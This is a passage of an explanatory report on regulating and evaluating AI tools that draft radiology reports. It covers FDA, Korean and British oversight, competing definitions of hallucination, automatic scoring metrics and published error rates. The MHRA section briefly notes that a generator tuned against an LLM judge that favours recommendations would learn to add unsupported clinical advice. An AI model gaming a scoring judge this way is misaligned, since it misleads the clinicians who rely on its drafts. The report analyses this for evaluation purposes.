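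The type of model does not seem to be the obstacle to clearance. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth that runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes the product as detecting and locating suspected abnormalities, so the FDA could assess it as detection software. Similarly, Aidoc says First Read shares its architecture with a cleared program that triages abdominal CT scans. But clearance for detection does not cover the text that a related product might write.

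### Validating thousands of findings

A company usually tests a detection program on one abnormality at a time, but a drafting model could mention thousands of findings. Blankemeier told Palmer that testing for every one would be "infeasible."

Researchers need roughly 140 scans that show a finding to measure a detection rate of about 90% to within five percentage points. If the finding appears on one scan in 10,000, they would have to search about 1.4 million scans to collect that many, and repeat the search for the next rare finding. Each finding also has a location, a severity and often a comparison with the prior study, any of which can be wrong independently of the others.

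False alarms also become more important. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that developers who used to concentrate on catching abnormalities now also have to be "highly specific". Suppose a model checks for 1,000 findings instead of the 63 in the abdominal CT example, and its errors are again independent. For 95% of drafts to be free of false alarms, each finding could be falsely reported on only about one scan in 20,000.

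The alternative is to judge the report as a whole, but it is unclear what counts as a correct report. In *AI-based report generation*, the radiology AI blogger jryoungw asks whether a draft must match a radiologist's wording, cover the clinically significant findings, or also mention harmless variations. Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that many of the relevant judgements are subjective, including whether a radiologist would accept the draft. A whole-report score can also hide a dangerous weakness, because a model that misses every case of a condition found on one scan in 1,000 loses only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy.

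MedTech Dive's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* reports that the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, and is looking at benchmarks as part of its review. The agency has also proposed letting the makers of underlying models voluntarily file information about them, since a company that builds on someone else's model may not know how it works.

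Another response is to test less before sale and monitor more closely afterwards. Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt certain radiology software from premarket review. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company argued that the American process pushes manufacturers to offer narrow, single-task versions of their products. The consultancy Innolitics' *Intelligence Brief March 2026* reports that the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America both opposed the petition as written. They cited weak monitoring of products after sale and the risk that AI would fail without anyone noticing.

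The FDA refused the petition to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey) quotes the agency's reasoning that holding one clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes behind even that device. The agency suggested that companies agree with it in advance on plans for future changes. The petition concerned detection and diagnosis software, but the refusal makes it unlikely that the FDA will allow drafting tools onto the market on a promise of later monitoring. The most workable compromise is probably to test the dangerous findings one by one and the rest of the draft as a whole. Aidoc's four-finding designation would fit this plan, but it does not indicate what evidence the FDA will eventually require.

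### Approval in South Korea

South Korea has gone further, approving Soombit.ai's chest X-ray drafting tool, AIRead-CXR, in April 2026 and a second product, DEEPNOID's M4CXR, in June. *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026) reports that M4CXR holds a Class 3 approval from the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety and writes preliminary text on 41 types of normal and abnormal findings. The fixed list makes validation easier, since 41 findings are feasible to test.

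DEEPNOID's trial used past X-rays from several hospitals and compared the rate of incorrect diagnoses in the software's drafts with the rate in radiologists' reports. The company says the drafts were "not inferior", overall and separately for outpatients, inpatients, emergency patients and people attending screening. In such a trial, "not inferior" means worse by no more than a margin the researchers chose beforehand, so a hospital should ask for the margin and both error rates. Because the trial tested the software alone, it also cannot show what happens when a busy radiologist works from the draft, including any effect of automation bias.

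Korean chest radiologists had been more cautious the year before. For the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology's 2025 position statement, which jryoungw summarises, 20 specialists assessed drafts by AIRead-CXR and another product, KARA-CXR, for 60 chest X-rays from their own hospitals. They considered six settings, from health screening to intensive care. They reached a positive consensus on only two questions, agreeing that the tools were reliable for screening and that hospitals with radiologists could appropriately use them for it if a radiologist validated every report. Accuracy was about 86% in screening and 60–69% in the other settings, though jryoungw notes that the low rate of disease among people screened may explain some of the difference.

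The panel did not assess M4CXR, so its view does not contradict DEEPNOID's trial. But a Korean hospital may now lawfully use AIRead-CXR even though a specialist society, based on the evidence of 2025, endorsed such tools only for screening.

### Britain and the European Union

The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has studied an impression generator in detail without deciding how to regulate it. Its AI Airlock lets companies work through regulatory problems with the agency before seeking approval. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers four products, including AutoImpression, an early-stage Philips program that uses an LLM to write the impression. Most of the companies wanted to explore which software counts as a medical device, but the pilot lacked the time and resources to do so.

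Philips instead studied whether synthetic reports could help test such a program. Real collections contain too few examples of some patients and abnormalities, so the company had an LLM write 4,000 reports modeled on real hospital reports but with different findings. An LLM then wrote impressions, and another LLM scored each one from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness (whether the impression is based on the findings).

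Two radiologists reviewed the judge's scores for 70 pairs of reports and impressions, which gave 140 verdicts on each measure. They agreed with the judge in 84% of verdicts on clarity, 78% on groundedness, 75% on accuracy and 65% on completeness. These figures may overstate the judge's reliability, since agreeing with a score is easier than arriving at the same one independently. The judge also gave higher scores to impressions that contained recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were appropriate. The radiologists considered some recommendations, such as advice to operate, outside a radiologist's role. A developer who tuned a generator to raise its scores from this judge would be training it to add unsupported advice.

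The MHRA's main worry was that if one language model writes the test material and another marks the answers, both may make the same errors. British device regulations do not specify whether synthetic data can count as evidence of compliance. A hospital that receives test results from a vendor should therefore ask how many of the reports came from real patients and how many of the scores came from radiologists.

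The report also identifies a conflict over how to treat hallucinations. A manufacturer might state a 2% hallucination rate and consider a product that meets it to be working as described. But once a false sentence enters a patient's record, the rules on accurate health records under the Health and Social Care Act 2008 also apply, and they make no allowance for a product's expected error rate.

In February 2025 the MHRA held a workshop on hallucinations with clinicians, developers and other regulators. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, is not formal policy but records a proposal from some participants to sort uses into three zones. Language models would not be allowed to work without human oversight in "no-go areas", where errors could be severe. They could write and summarise clinical documents under close supervision in "caution zones", and do administrative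 work in "safe zones". An impression generator fits the caution zone. An image-to-text system is harder to place, because it writes a document but also makes the diagnostic observations in it.

The participants also suggested setting an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and monitoring it afterwards. But a limit on hallucinations alone would favor software that leaves things out. An early version of SmartGuideline, a program in the pilot that answers questions about clinical guidelines, produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests but wrongly declined to answer 35 times. A clinician can see that an answer is missing, but a draft radiology report that leaves out a pneumothorax looks complete, so any threshold for reports would need to limit omissions too.

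In the European Union, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation places software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The rule applies whether the input is an image or text. An impression generator may therefore need certification in Europe even if the FDA would not regulate it.

### Workload and radiologists' doubts

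The companies cite delays as the reason to move quickly. Aidoc points to research by the Neiman Health Policy Institute showing that interpretation times for outpatient scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, and says that waiting for CT results can add up to 150 minutes to an emergency visit. Blankemeier argues that the number of scans is growing faster than the number of radiologists. Existing AI has not solved these delays. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the RSNA, says detection and triage programs can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which alerts are false.

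The delays are a good reason to want better tools, but most of the evidence that drafting tools shorten them comes from the companies. Cognita's owner reports an 18% gain in efficiency from preliminary internal data. Harrison.ai reports a 49% cut in reporting time from a pilot study, more than three times the 15.5% that Northwestern measured in everyday care. Harrison.ai also found that its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, across 14 important findings. This could benefit patients, but how much depends on how many false findings the same drafts contained.

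Hong accepts that drafting tools are coming and can save time, but she has doubts about their quality and their possible effect on the people who check their drafts. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, she describes comparing four models. Radiologists found between 28% and 67% of the drafts acceptable, depending on the model, and hallucination rates ranged from 5% to 55%. With a spread that wide, a hospital would learn very little about the product it is buying from a general permission to use drafting software. Hong expects developers to solve hallucination soon, but points out that revising a poor draft can take more effort than writing a report from scratch, and that no legal framework assigns responsibility when AI misses a finding. She also asked Palmer whether radiologists would dilute their own expertise by accepting "some mediocre AI generated report".

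Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, agrees with part of this. He told Palmer that a draft has to be very accurate to help at all, because radiologists gain nothing from text they do not trust.

Many hospitals are choosing reporting software before these questions have answers. Microsoft planned to end support for PowerScribe 360, a widely used dictation program, in the summer of 2026, and Sokka says practices looking for a replacement are already trying to predict which vendors will be ready to draft reports from images. If a hospital buys a platform because it may later offer this function, the contract should list the functions that are currently authorised and require the vendor to ask the hospital before switching on any others.

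## Defining and counting unsupported statements

A hallucination rate depends on which statements are counted, what the count is divided by, and who judges the statements. Each of these choices can change the rate severalfold. Differences in counting alone could produce a gap between two studies as wide as the one Hong found among four drafting models.

### Three definitions applied to one draft

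Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, tested five drafting models on emergency patients in Seoul. They defined a hallucination as information that could not come from a single frontal chest X-ray, such as an unsupported measurement or a reference to a side view, an earlier scan or the patient's history. Wang and Li instead counted plausible findings that were factually wrong. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used a third definition, suited to models that work from text. They checked notes of medical consultations and counted sentences that the transcript did not support.

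Suppose a VLM receives one frontal X-ray of the patient from the sample report, who has a small right pneumothorax, a small left effusion and nothing else wrong. It drafts the ten sentences below. For the last column, suppose instead an LLM had written the same sentences from the radiologist's dictation: "New small right pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion, unchanged. Heart size normal. No fracture."

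| Sentence in the draft | Could not come from the image | Finding the patient does not have | Absent from the dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The windpipe is central. | | | Counts |
| 2. The heart is normal in size. | | | |
| 3. The central chest is not widened. | | | Counts |
| 4. There is a small left pleural effusion. | | | |
| 5. The effusion is unchanged since the last X-ray. | Counts | | |
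| 6. There is no right pleural effusion. | | | Counts |
| 7. There is no lung opacity. | | | Counts |
| 8. There is a fracture of the right sixth rib. | | Counts | Counts |
| 9. The other bones are intact. | | | |
| 10. The radiologist telephoned Dr Shah. | Counts | | Counts |
| **Share of sentences** | **20%** | **10%** | **60%** |

None of the three columns includes the worst error, the missing pneumothorax.

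The first definition also misses the invented fracture, because ribs are visible on an X-ray. When one of the Seoul models reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there, Lim and colleagues recorded it as a false positive, not a hallucination. A reader can apply this definition without knowing what is wrong with the patient, but the count depends on what the model received. If the hospital supplies the March X-ray, sentence 5 no longer counts as a hallucination, even if the model compares the two images wrongly.

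The second definition counts the fracture but not the comparison or the telephone call. It also requires someone to establish what the patient has, using a CT scan or a panel of radiologists, and any mistake in doing so affects the rate.

The third definition covers everything the LLM added, including four normal observations that are true. A strict reviewer would count those because the radiologist never said them, while a lenient one might exclude them and report 20%. The definition does not cover errors that were already in the dictation, such as a "no" that speech recognition dropped.

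Some definitions are much narrower. *Enhancing Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) Report Comprehension in Spinal Trauma* defines hallucination as content that is completely fabricated, factually wrong and unrelated to the original report, and found none in its plain-language explanations. Under that definition, the rib fracture might not count, because the dictation does mention fractures. Salehi and colleagues use a broader definition that includes omissions, so the missing pneumothorax would count.

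In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, FDA scientists Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) write that medicine has no universally recognised definition of "hallucination", and suggest limiting the term to errors that the user could believe. If a model falsely reported a broken rib on a chest X-ray, the error would qualify, but a broken knee would not, because any radiologist would notice it. They divide hallucinations into impactful and benign ones, and warn that a benign one can become impactful if a doctor later relies on it. Their definition is hard to turn into a count, since what seems plausible depends on the reader's expertise. But it draws attention to the danger that a model that makes fewer errors could still harm more patients if its errors are more believable.

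### Sentences, reports and ratings

Suppose a hospital counts a sentence as hallucinated if it reports a false finding or could not have come from the image. Three of the ten sentences in the draft above (5, 8 and 10) meet this definition, so the hallucination rate is 30% per sentence. The rate per report is 100%, because the only report counted contains at least one such sentence.

Suppose software writes 100 reports of ten sentences each, and the only errors are three unsupported sentences in one report. The error rate is 0.3% of sentences or 1% of reports. If the three sentences were in three different reports, the sentence rate would still be 0.3%, but the report rate would be 3%. A vendor could also halve the sentence rate without removing any fabrications by adding ten accurate sentences about normal findings to every report.

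When several readers judge each report, the rate can also be calculated per rating. If three radiologists each judge the 100 reports, they produce 300 ratings. Suppose two of them mark the bad draft as hallucinated and the third does not. The rate is then 0.7% of ratings, 1% of reports if one reader's objection is enough, and 0% of reports if all three must agree. Lim and colleagues used ratings. Three readers judged 475 reports from each source, so the denominator for each source is 1,425. Four positive ratings could come from as many as four reports or as few as two. Lim and colleagues also recorded one hallucination in the radiologists' own reports, but attributed it to a reader's subjective view of a false-positive finding.

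Even experienced radiologists disagree on how many errors a report contains. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, analysed the error counts of six radiologists who had each checked 200 generated reports. Pairs of radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 clinically significant errors per report, ranging from 0.50 for the closest pair to 1.37 for the furthest. A measured error rate therefore depends on which radiologists check the reports.

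A count can also give more weight to dangerous errors. *CRIMSON* (2026) describes a score that compares the total weight of a draft's correct findings with that of its false ones. If the patient has an abnormality, a score of zero means that the draft is no more useful than a template describing a normal scan. Suppose an effusion has a weight of 1 and a rib fracture 2. The ten-sentence draft gains 1 for the effusion and loses 2 for the invented fracture, so it scores below zero, and the template would have been a better starting point for the radiologist. If the fracture had a weight of 0.5, the same draft would score above zero. These weights are illustrative, but any weighted score depends on such choices, and a hospital should ask to see the weights used.

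### Grading errors by harm

Asgari and colleagues grade the severity of errors in more detail. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts, mostly of mock consultations with family doctors. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and checked whether each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript was covered in the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

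The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), 84 of them major. The notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), 286 of them major. The two percentages can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. By count, omissions were about nine times as common as hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, because 44% were major compared with 17% of omissions. That is true of a single error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

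The 1.47% is also a rate per sentence, and the rate per note would be higher. The average note had 29 sentences, and the 191 hallucinations could have affected up to 36% of the 450 notes. The share could not be higher because one experiment alone produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. In that experiment, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. Another set of instructions produced only three hallucinations in 25 notes. The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments and does not describe any one version of the software.

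For the major errors, the framework adds two further judgements, based on methods for assessing medical devices:

- **Consequence.** The five levels run from minor, such as brief inconvenience to one patient, to catastrophic, which requires death or severe lasting harm to more than one. The death of a single patient is "major", the second-highest level.
- **Likelihood.** The five levels run from very low, for errors in fewer than 1% of notes, to very high, for errors in more than 90%.

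A chart then combines the two levels into a risk score. The likelihood bands are wide enough that an error counts as "medium" whether it appears in 3 of 25 notes or in 14, so a large improvement might not change the score.

On this scale, a missed pneumothorax that led to one death would rate as major. If a drafting model missed pneumothoraces repeatedly, the consequence could be catastrophic, which is a good reason to grade patterns of error as well as single reports. The invented fracture might lead only to an extra scan and some worry.

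The method may suit radiology, but the rates do not apply there. Asgari and colleagues did not study imaging, and their reviewers could check each sentence against a transcript, whereas an X-ray provides no list of statements to check against. Asgari and colleagues also all worked for Tortus AI, and their experiments started from the company's own prompts.

### How 44% of studies can become 44% of reports

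Researchers who repeat a published rate can leave out its denominator. In *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that a review by Artsi and colleagues examined nine studies and found "hallucinations in 44%", misdiagnoses in 55% and missing details in 66%. These percentages appear to be shares of the nine studies, but a hurried reader could conclude that language models hallucinate in almost half of all radiology reports.

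The arithmetic suggests that the review's figures of 44%, 55% and 66% are shares of studies. Four, five and six studies out of nine are 44.4%, 55.6% and 66.7%, which become 44, 55 and 66 without the decimals. The abstract of the review's preprint, *Large Language Models in Radiology Reporting*, confirms that there were nine studies but does not mention a 44% rate. It states that all the models showed hallucinations, so the 44% may be the share of studies that reported them in some particular way.

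Readers can learn almost nothing about how often a model fabricates from the share of studies that found hallucinations. If four of nine studies found them, the share is 44%, whether those four each found one hallucination in 1,000 reports or one in every report.

Yi and colleagues also repeat a figure from Salehi and colleagues, that 8–15% of "outputs" contain hallucinations. An output could be a sentence, an answer or a whole report. Salehi and colleagues count omissions as hallucinations, so some of these outputs may contain nothing false.

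### Automatic scores

Checking reports by hand is slow, so researchers often use a program to compare each draft with the radiologist's report, called the reference. If the radiologist overlooked a pneumothorax, a draft that correctly describes it will lose points.

The oldest scores, BLEU and ROUGE, come from research on translation and summarisation. They measure how many words and short sequences of words the two texts share. BLEU mainly asks how much of the draft appears in the reference, and ROUGE how much of the reference appears in the draft. Consider a two-sentence report and two drafts:

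> Reference: There is no pneumothorax. The heart is normal in size.  
> Draft A: There is a pneumothorax. The heart is normal in size.  
> Draft B: Pneumothorax absent. Cardiac size within normal limits.

Draft A would score higher than Draft B on both measures, even though Draft B is correct and Draft A reverses the most important finding. Draft A shares nine of its ten words with the reference, and seven of its nine pairs of neighbouring words. Draft B shares three of its seven words and no pairs.

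RadGraph F1 compares the medical content of a draft report with that of a reference report. *Recent Progress in Deep Learning for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2026) explains that a program extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them from both reports, then counts the matches. The F1 score combines the share of the draft's items that match with the share of the reference's items that match. RadGraph labels findings as present or absent, so reversing one should remove a match. But if 19 of 20 items in each report still match, the score is 0.95, whether the unmatched item is a collapsed lung or a harmless scar. The extraction can also fail, and *RadMatch* (2026) describes metrics of this type as brittle when reports contain negation or uncertainty.

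Newer scores use a language model as the judge. GREEN, which Ostmeier and colleagues developed, counts the findings that match and sorts the errors into six types: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that the reference does not contain, and a missing comparison. It then calculates:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

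Suppose the judge compares the ten-sentence draft with the findings in the sample report. It matches the effusion and the heart size, and counts the invented fracture and the missing pneumothorax as significant errors. The score is 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. A draft with two omissions and no fabrications would also score 0.5, so a hospital interested in fabrication needs the counts for each type of error. GREEN would not penalise the model for guessing "unchanged" either, because the radiologist, who had the March X-ray, wrote the same word.

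RadFact splits both reports into single findings and uses a language model to check whether each one follows from the other report. For the same draft, four of the ten sentences follow from the reference, and two of the reference's four statements follow from the draft. The draft's four true normal observations lower the first figure because the reference doesn't mention them. This is a serious problem when radiologists write briefly, as in the Seoul study, where their reports had a median length of five words.

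These judges also make mistakes. In *Fluent but wrong*, Mall describes a lower spine report in which someone changed "lytic" (bone has been destroyed) to "sclerotic" (bone has become abnormally dense). RadFact still gave the altered report a perfect 1.00. Mall works for Harrison.ai, which is developing a rival score, and one example does not give an error rate. However, Mall also reports a failure of the company's own metric, which marked an answer wrong for stating that a stent had "slipped out of its original position" because the expected word was "migrated".

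The evidence for GREEN is stronger. Its scores correlated at 0.63 with the radiologists' total error counts, compared with 0.47 for RadGraph. But its counts of significant errors differed from those of individual radiologists by an average of 1.02 per report, somewhat more than the radiologists differed from one another. The developers trained it on GPT-4's judgements, so it may have learned GPT-4's mistakes. Wang and Li's own language-model judge reached an F1 score of 0.907 against 250 human annotations.

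More recent methods are designed to make each error traceable. *RadSEM* (2026) rewrites reports as statements that each describe one finding in one place, and gives special attention to contradictory pairs. RadMatch records a verdict and a level of clinical significance for every finding, so a reviewer can look up the two findings behind each error.

A hospital can test any of these scores with a few altered reports. *ReEvalMed* (2025) provides suitable examples. In one, left-sided rib fractures become right-sided, a significant error. In another, a "left retrocardiac opacity" becomes an opacity behind the heart on the left side, which means the same thing. A useful score should drop for the first change and stay about the same for the second.

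### The Pieces settlement

A Texas dispute shows why these details matter when a hospital buys software. Pieces Technologies sold a product that used generative AI to summarise patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company in September 2024. According to the Attorney General's office, at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying the company with patient data in real time.

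Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* quotes two of the figures Pieces advertised, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal. The Attorney General's office investigated and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had not misrepresented its hallucination rate. The settlement imposed no financial penalty and did not establish the true rate.

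The advertised rate of one per 100,000 could refer to sentences, summaries or patients. If it refers to sentences and each summary has 30 of them, the rate per summary could be 30 times higher. The claim also covers only "severe" and "critical" errors, so the rate depends on who classifies them. The study by Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations at a rate of about 650 per 100,000 sentences. That study used different software and a different definition, so it cannot disprove the company's claim, but a rate hundreds of times lower needs very strong evidence. Someone would have to check about 300,000 items to support the claim, even if none contained a severe error.

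For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to explain any such figure in its marketing. According to a legal commentary in the AI Incident Database, Pieces must state what the metric means and how the company defines and calculates it. A hospital can ask every vendor for the same information. It should also ask what input the model received, who judged the output and how many omissions they found. It should request a sample of the judged reports so that its own radiologists can repeat the count.

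## Reading the published error rates for drafts made from images

Published error rates for reports drafted from scans range from well under 1% to more than 90%. Studies count errors differently, so the most informative ones had the same people judge several models and the radiologists' own reports by the same rules. The fullest such comparison comes from Seoul.

### Five models and the original reports

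Lim and colleagues selected 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department between January 2022 and April 2025 with fever, breathlessness, a cough or similar symptoms. All had a chest X-ray and chest CT on the same day. Five VLMs drafted a report on each X-ray: AIRead (from the Korean company Soombit.ai), Lingshu (Alibaba), MAIRA-2 (Microsoft), MedGemma (Google DeepMind) and MedVersa (Harvard). Each X-ray also had a sixth report, which the hospital's radiologist had written at the time.

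Three chest radiologists looked at each X-ray and rated all six reports in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They used RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scale, where a score of 3b means an unacceptable and clinically significant disagreement. They separately recorded hallucinations, meaning information that a single frontal X-ray could not supply, and judged whether each report was acceptable as written or with minor changes.

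| Source of report | Hallucination | RADPEER 3b | Acceptable | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 65.6% | 19 words |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 63.7% | 46 words |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 41.1% | 32 words |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 71.4% | 275 words |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 84.5% | 10 words |
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 74.3% | 5 words |

The percentages are shares of all ratings. A hospital choosing between MAIRA-2 and Lingshu by hallucination rate would pick Lingshu, even though it had by far the most serious disagreements. The radiologists hardly ever hallucinated by this definition, yet almost 14% of the ratings of their reports were 3b.

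One of the patients was a 26-year-old man with chest pain and a large right pneumothorax. MedVersa described the pneumothorax correctly but added a statement about communicating with a physician, which counts as a hallucination. Lingshu omitted the pneumothorax, which could have harmed the patient far more but does not count toward its hallucination rate.

### What the models received

The researchers gave each model only one image and left blank any inputs for an earlier scan, a side view or the patient's history. This probably hurt MAIRA-2 most, because Microsoft designed it to use all three. If it had received an earlier scan, fewer of its comparisons would have counted as hallucinations. The 17.4% therefore applies to MAIRA-2 without its usual inputs, which could also be missing in a hospital when a patient is new or an old scan fails to load.

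MedGemma's result also depends on its prompt. The researchers gave a small version, with 4 billion parameters, the prompt "Describe this X-ray", and it produced long lists of possibilities and sometimes unfinished sentences. A request for a brief radiology report might have produced quite different output.

The radiologists' 0.1% is weak evidence of how often people fabricate. Before the comparison, Lim and colleagues excluded 19 patients whose original reports made comparisons and two whose reports relied heavily on clinical information. For the hallucination count, they also excluded three patients whose reports contained measurements. The definition counts these kinds of statement. The exclusions were reasonable, but they left almost nothing that could count against the radiologists. The 3b rates are a much better comparison between people and software.

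### How far to trust AIRead's lead

AIRead did better than the radiologists on serious disagreements and acceptability. It also rarely invents context, which its design may explain. According to the study's supplement, its image encoder locates suspicious areas and assigns them to 61 categories of finding, and the language model writes from these results, much like a findings-to-text component. This may make the model less likely to add invented details such as a telephone call.

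However, Soombit.ai is one of the three affiliations on the paper, so an independent repeat would be valuable. AIRead was also trained partly on reports written at Korean hospitals, and its short drafts resemble what Korean radiologists are used to reading. The researchers tested version 0.2.5, which was for research use only, and a hospital should ask how it differs from the product South Korea later approved.

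The readers often disagreed about AIRead's errors. Their published agreement figures imply that the four hallucination ratings came from four different reports, each flagged by only one reader. For at least 58 of AIRead's 76 ratings of 3b, neither of the other two readers gave the report a 3b. By contrast, all three readers gave a 3b to at least 82 of Lingshu's reports. The gap between the best and worst models is therefore reliable, but AIRead's exact figure of 5.3% depends heavily on which readers scored the reports.

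The radiologists' 13.9% is also uncertain. Trainees wrote most of the reports until February 2024, when a national strike by junior doctors left senior radiologists to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. The rate was 13.3% for the trainees' reports and 15.8% for the senior radiologists', and the higher rate may reflect the extra workload. But some radiologists may have seen the CT before finishing the X-ray report, which would have made their reports look better.

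### False findings that do not count as hallucinations

The CT scans allowed the researchers to check individual findings. A chest radiologist reviewed each CT for 15 abnormalities, and a program extracted the same abnormalities from the reports. The following counts are for three of them:

| Source | Pneumothorax: found (of 9) / false | Effusion: found (of 202) / false | Enlarged heart: found (of 75) / false |
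|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 7 / 1 | 87 / 7 | 16 / 7 |
| AIRead | 7 / 0 | 138 / 22 | 65 / 89 |
| MedGemma | 2 / 9 | 145 / 69 | 55 / 76 |
| MedVersa | 4 / 3 | 97 / 8 | 52 / 51 |
| MAIRA-2 | 5 / 2 | 88 / 24 | 54 / 58 |
| Lingshu | 0 / 2 | 43 / 27 | 65 / 155 |

Nine of the 11 pneumothoraces that MedGemma reported were not there. AIRead reported an enlarged heart in 89 of the 403 patients whose hearts were a normal size on CT. None of these errors counts as a hallucination under the study's definition, so AIRead's hallucination rate of 0.3% greatly understates how often it reports something false.

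Some of these errors count less against the models than others. Half the patients were X-rayed from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than it is. CT also shows small abnormalities that nobody could see on an X-ray, so comparing against it exaggerates how much both people and models missed. The program that extracted the findings may have misread some of MedGemma's long lists. And because there were only nine pneumothoraces, AIRead's true detection rate for them could be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

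There were enough effusions to show a real trade-off. AIRead found 51 more than the radiologists did but also falsely reported 15 more. That may be worthwhile in an emergency department if the radiologist removes the false ones. Neither the models nor the radiologists did well on rarer conditions. Ten patients had miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through both lungs, and no model or radiologist reported them in any of these patients.

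### HalluCXR

Wang and Li used a much broader definition in HalluCXR, so their rates are far higher. They tested six models on 856 X-rays from 220 patients. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, three openly available general-purpose models (Qwen2-VL, InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT) and BiomedCLIP, which matches images against a fixed list. In three separate requests per image, they asked each model to describe all the findings, say whether a named finding was present, and suggest possible diagnoses, for a total of 15,408 outputs.

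Wang and Li sorted the errors into eight types:

- an invented finding
- a missed finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- faulty clinical reasoning
- stock wording produced regardless of the image
- a contradiction within the output
- an invented detail

The published count is 44,888 errors, of which half were invented findings and 30% were missed findings. The true total is probably higher, because the count includes only these two types for GPT-5.1.

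Depending on the model, 61.9% to 82.3% of outputs contained an error, averaged across three very different tasks. For a hospital interested in draft reports, the closest match is the task of describing all findings, where error rates ranged from 79% to 97%. When asked for possible diagnoses, all five models that write freely made errors more than 96% of the time.

The yes-or-no questions produced the lowest rates, and Wang and Li recommend them as an inexpensive way to reduce hallucinations. Part of the improvement comes from the question format, because an answer about one finding has fewer chances to be wrong than a full description. In addition, the right answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so a model that always said "yes" would have been wrong on only 21% of questions. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, which both tended to answer "yes" by default, were wrong on 20.8% and 20.9%.

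### How well the automatic judging holds up

The answer key for HalluCXR came from a program that extracted 12 types of abnormality from the original reports. No radiologist read the images again, so the key repeated any omissions in those reports.

A keyword program then compared each output with the key. Two of the paper's co-authors, with training in clinical informatics, agreed with 97.6% of the program's flags, and the program caught 94.3% of the outputs they considered wrong. This suggests that the program applied the rules as intended, but not that radiologists would have reached the same verdicts. The figures showing which findings models invent and miss depend on this program and are probably sound as a broad pattern.

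The evidence for the rates of dangerous errors is weaker. Wang and Li report that 36% to 80% of outputs contained an error with direct clinical impact, but for most models, a language model made that judgement. In a check on 210 outputs, people considered 38 free of errors, and the judge flagged 34 of those. Its F1 score was 0.907, but a judge that flagged every output would have scored 0.90. Wang and Li also found that the judge's severity grade was within one level of the human grade 97% of the time, which is an easy standard to meet on a three-level scale.

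### What the HalluCXR mitigations achieved

The models' confidence ratings were not much help in identifying errors. Qwen2-VL rated its confidence at 100% for 89% of its answers, and nearly three-quarters of those answers contained an error.

Output length was a better warning sign. Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean ones. A 745-character limit would have flagged 69% of the outputs with errors and 11% of the clean ones. But much of this difference arises because the requests that produced long answers also produced the most errors. Among descriptions of findings alone, length separated outputs with errors from clean ones with a score of 0.645, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a length limit would be a poor safeguard for draft reports.

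The most promising method was to combine the models. For example, a hospital could run six models on each X-ray and accept a finding only if enough of them report it. This would filter out errors that only one model makes, but also real abnormalities that only one model notices.

| Rule for accepting a finding | Absent findings reported | Present findings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one model reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
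| At least three models report it | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| Votes weighted by how well each model's confidence matches its accuracy | 9.9% | 35.8% |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

Wang and Li's headline result, an 84.8% reduction in fabrication, comes from comparing the last row with the first, which is a weak baseline because few hospitals would accept everything that any of six models suggested. Even under the best rule, the combined models would invent roughly one finding for every two X-rays and miss half of the real ones. Wang and Li propose using them as a filter before a radiologist reads the scan. That might be useful, but six models cost about six times as much to run as one, and a set of three performed almost as well for half the price of six.

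### Normal and abnormal scans

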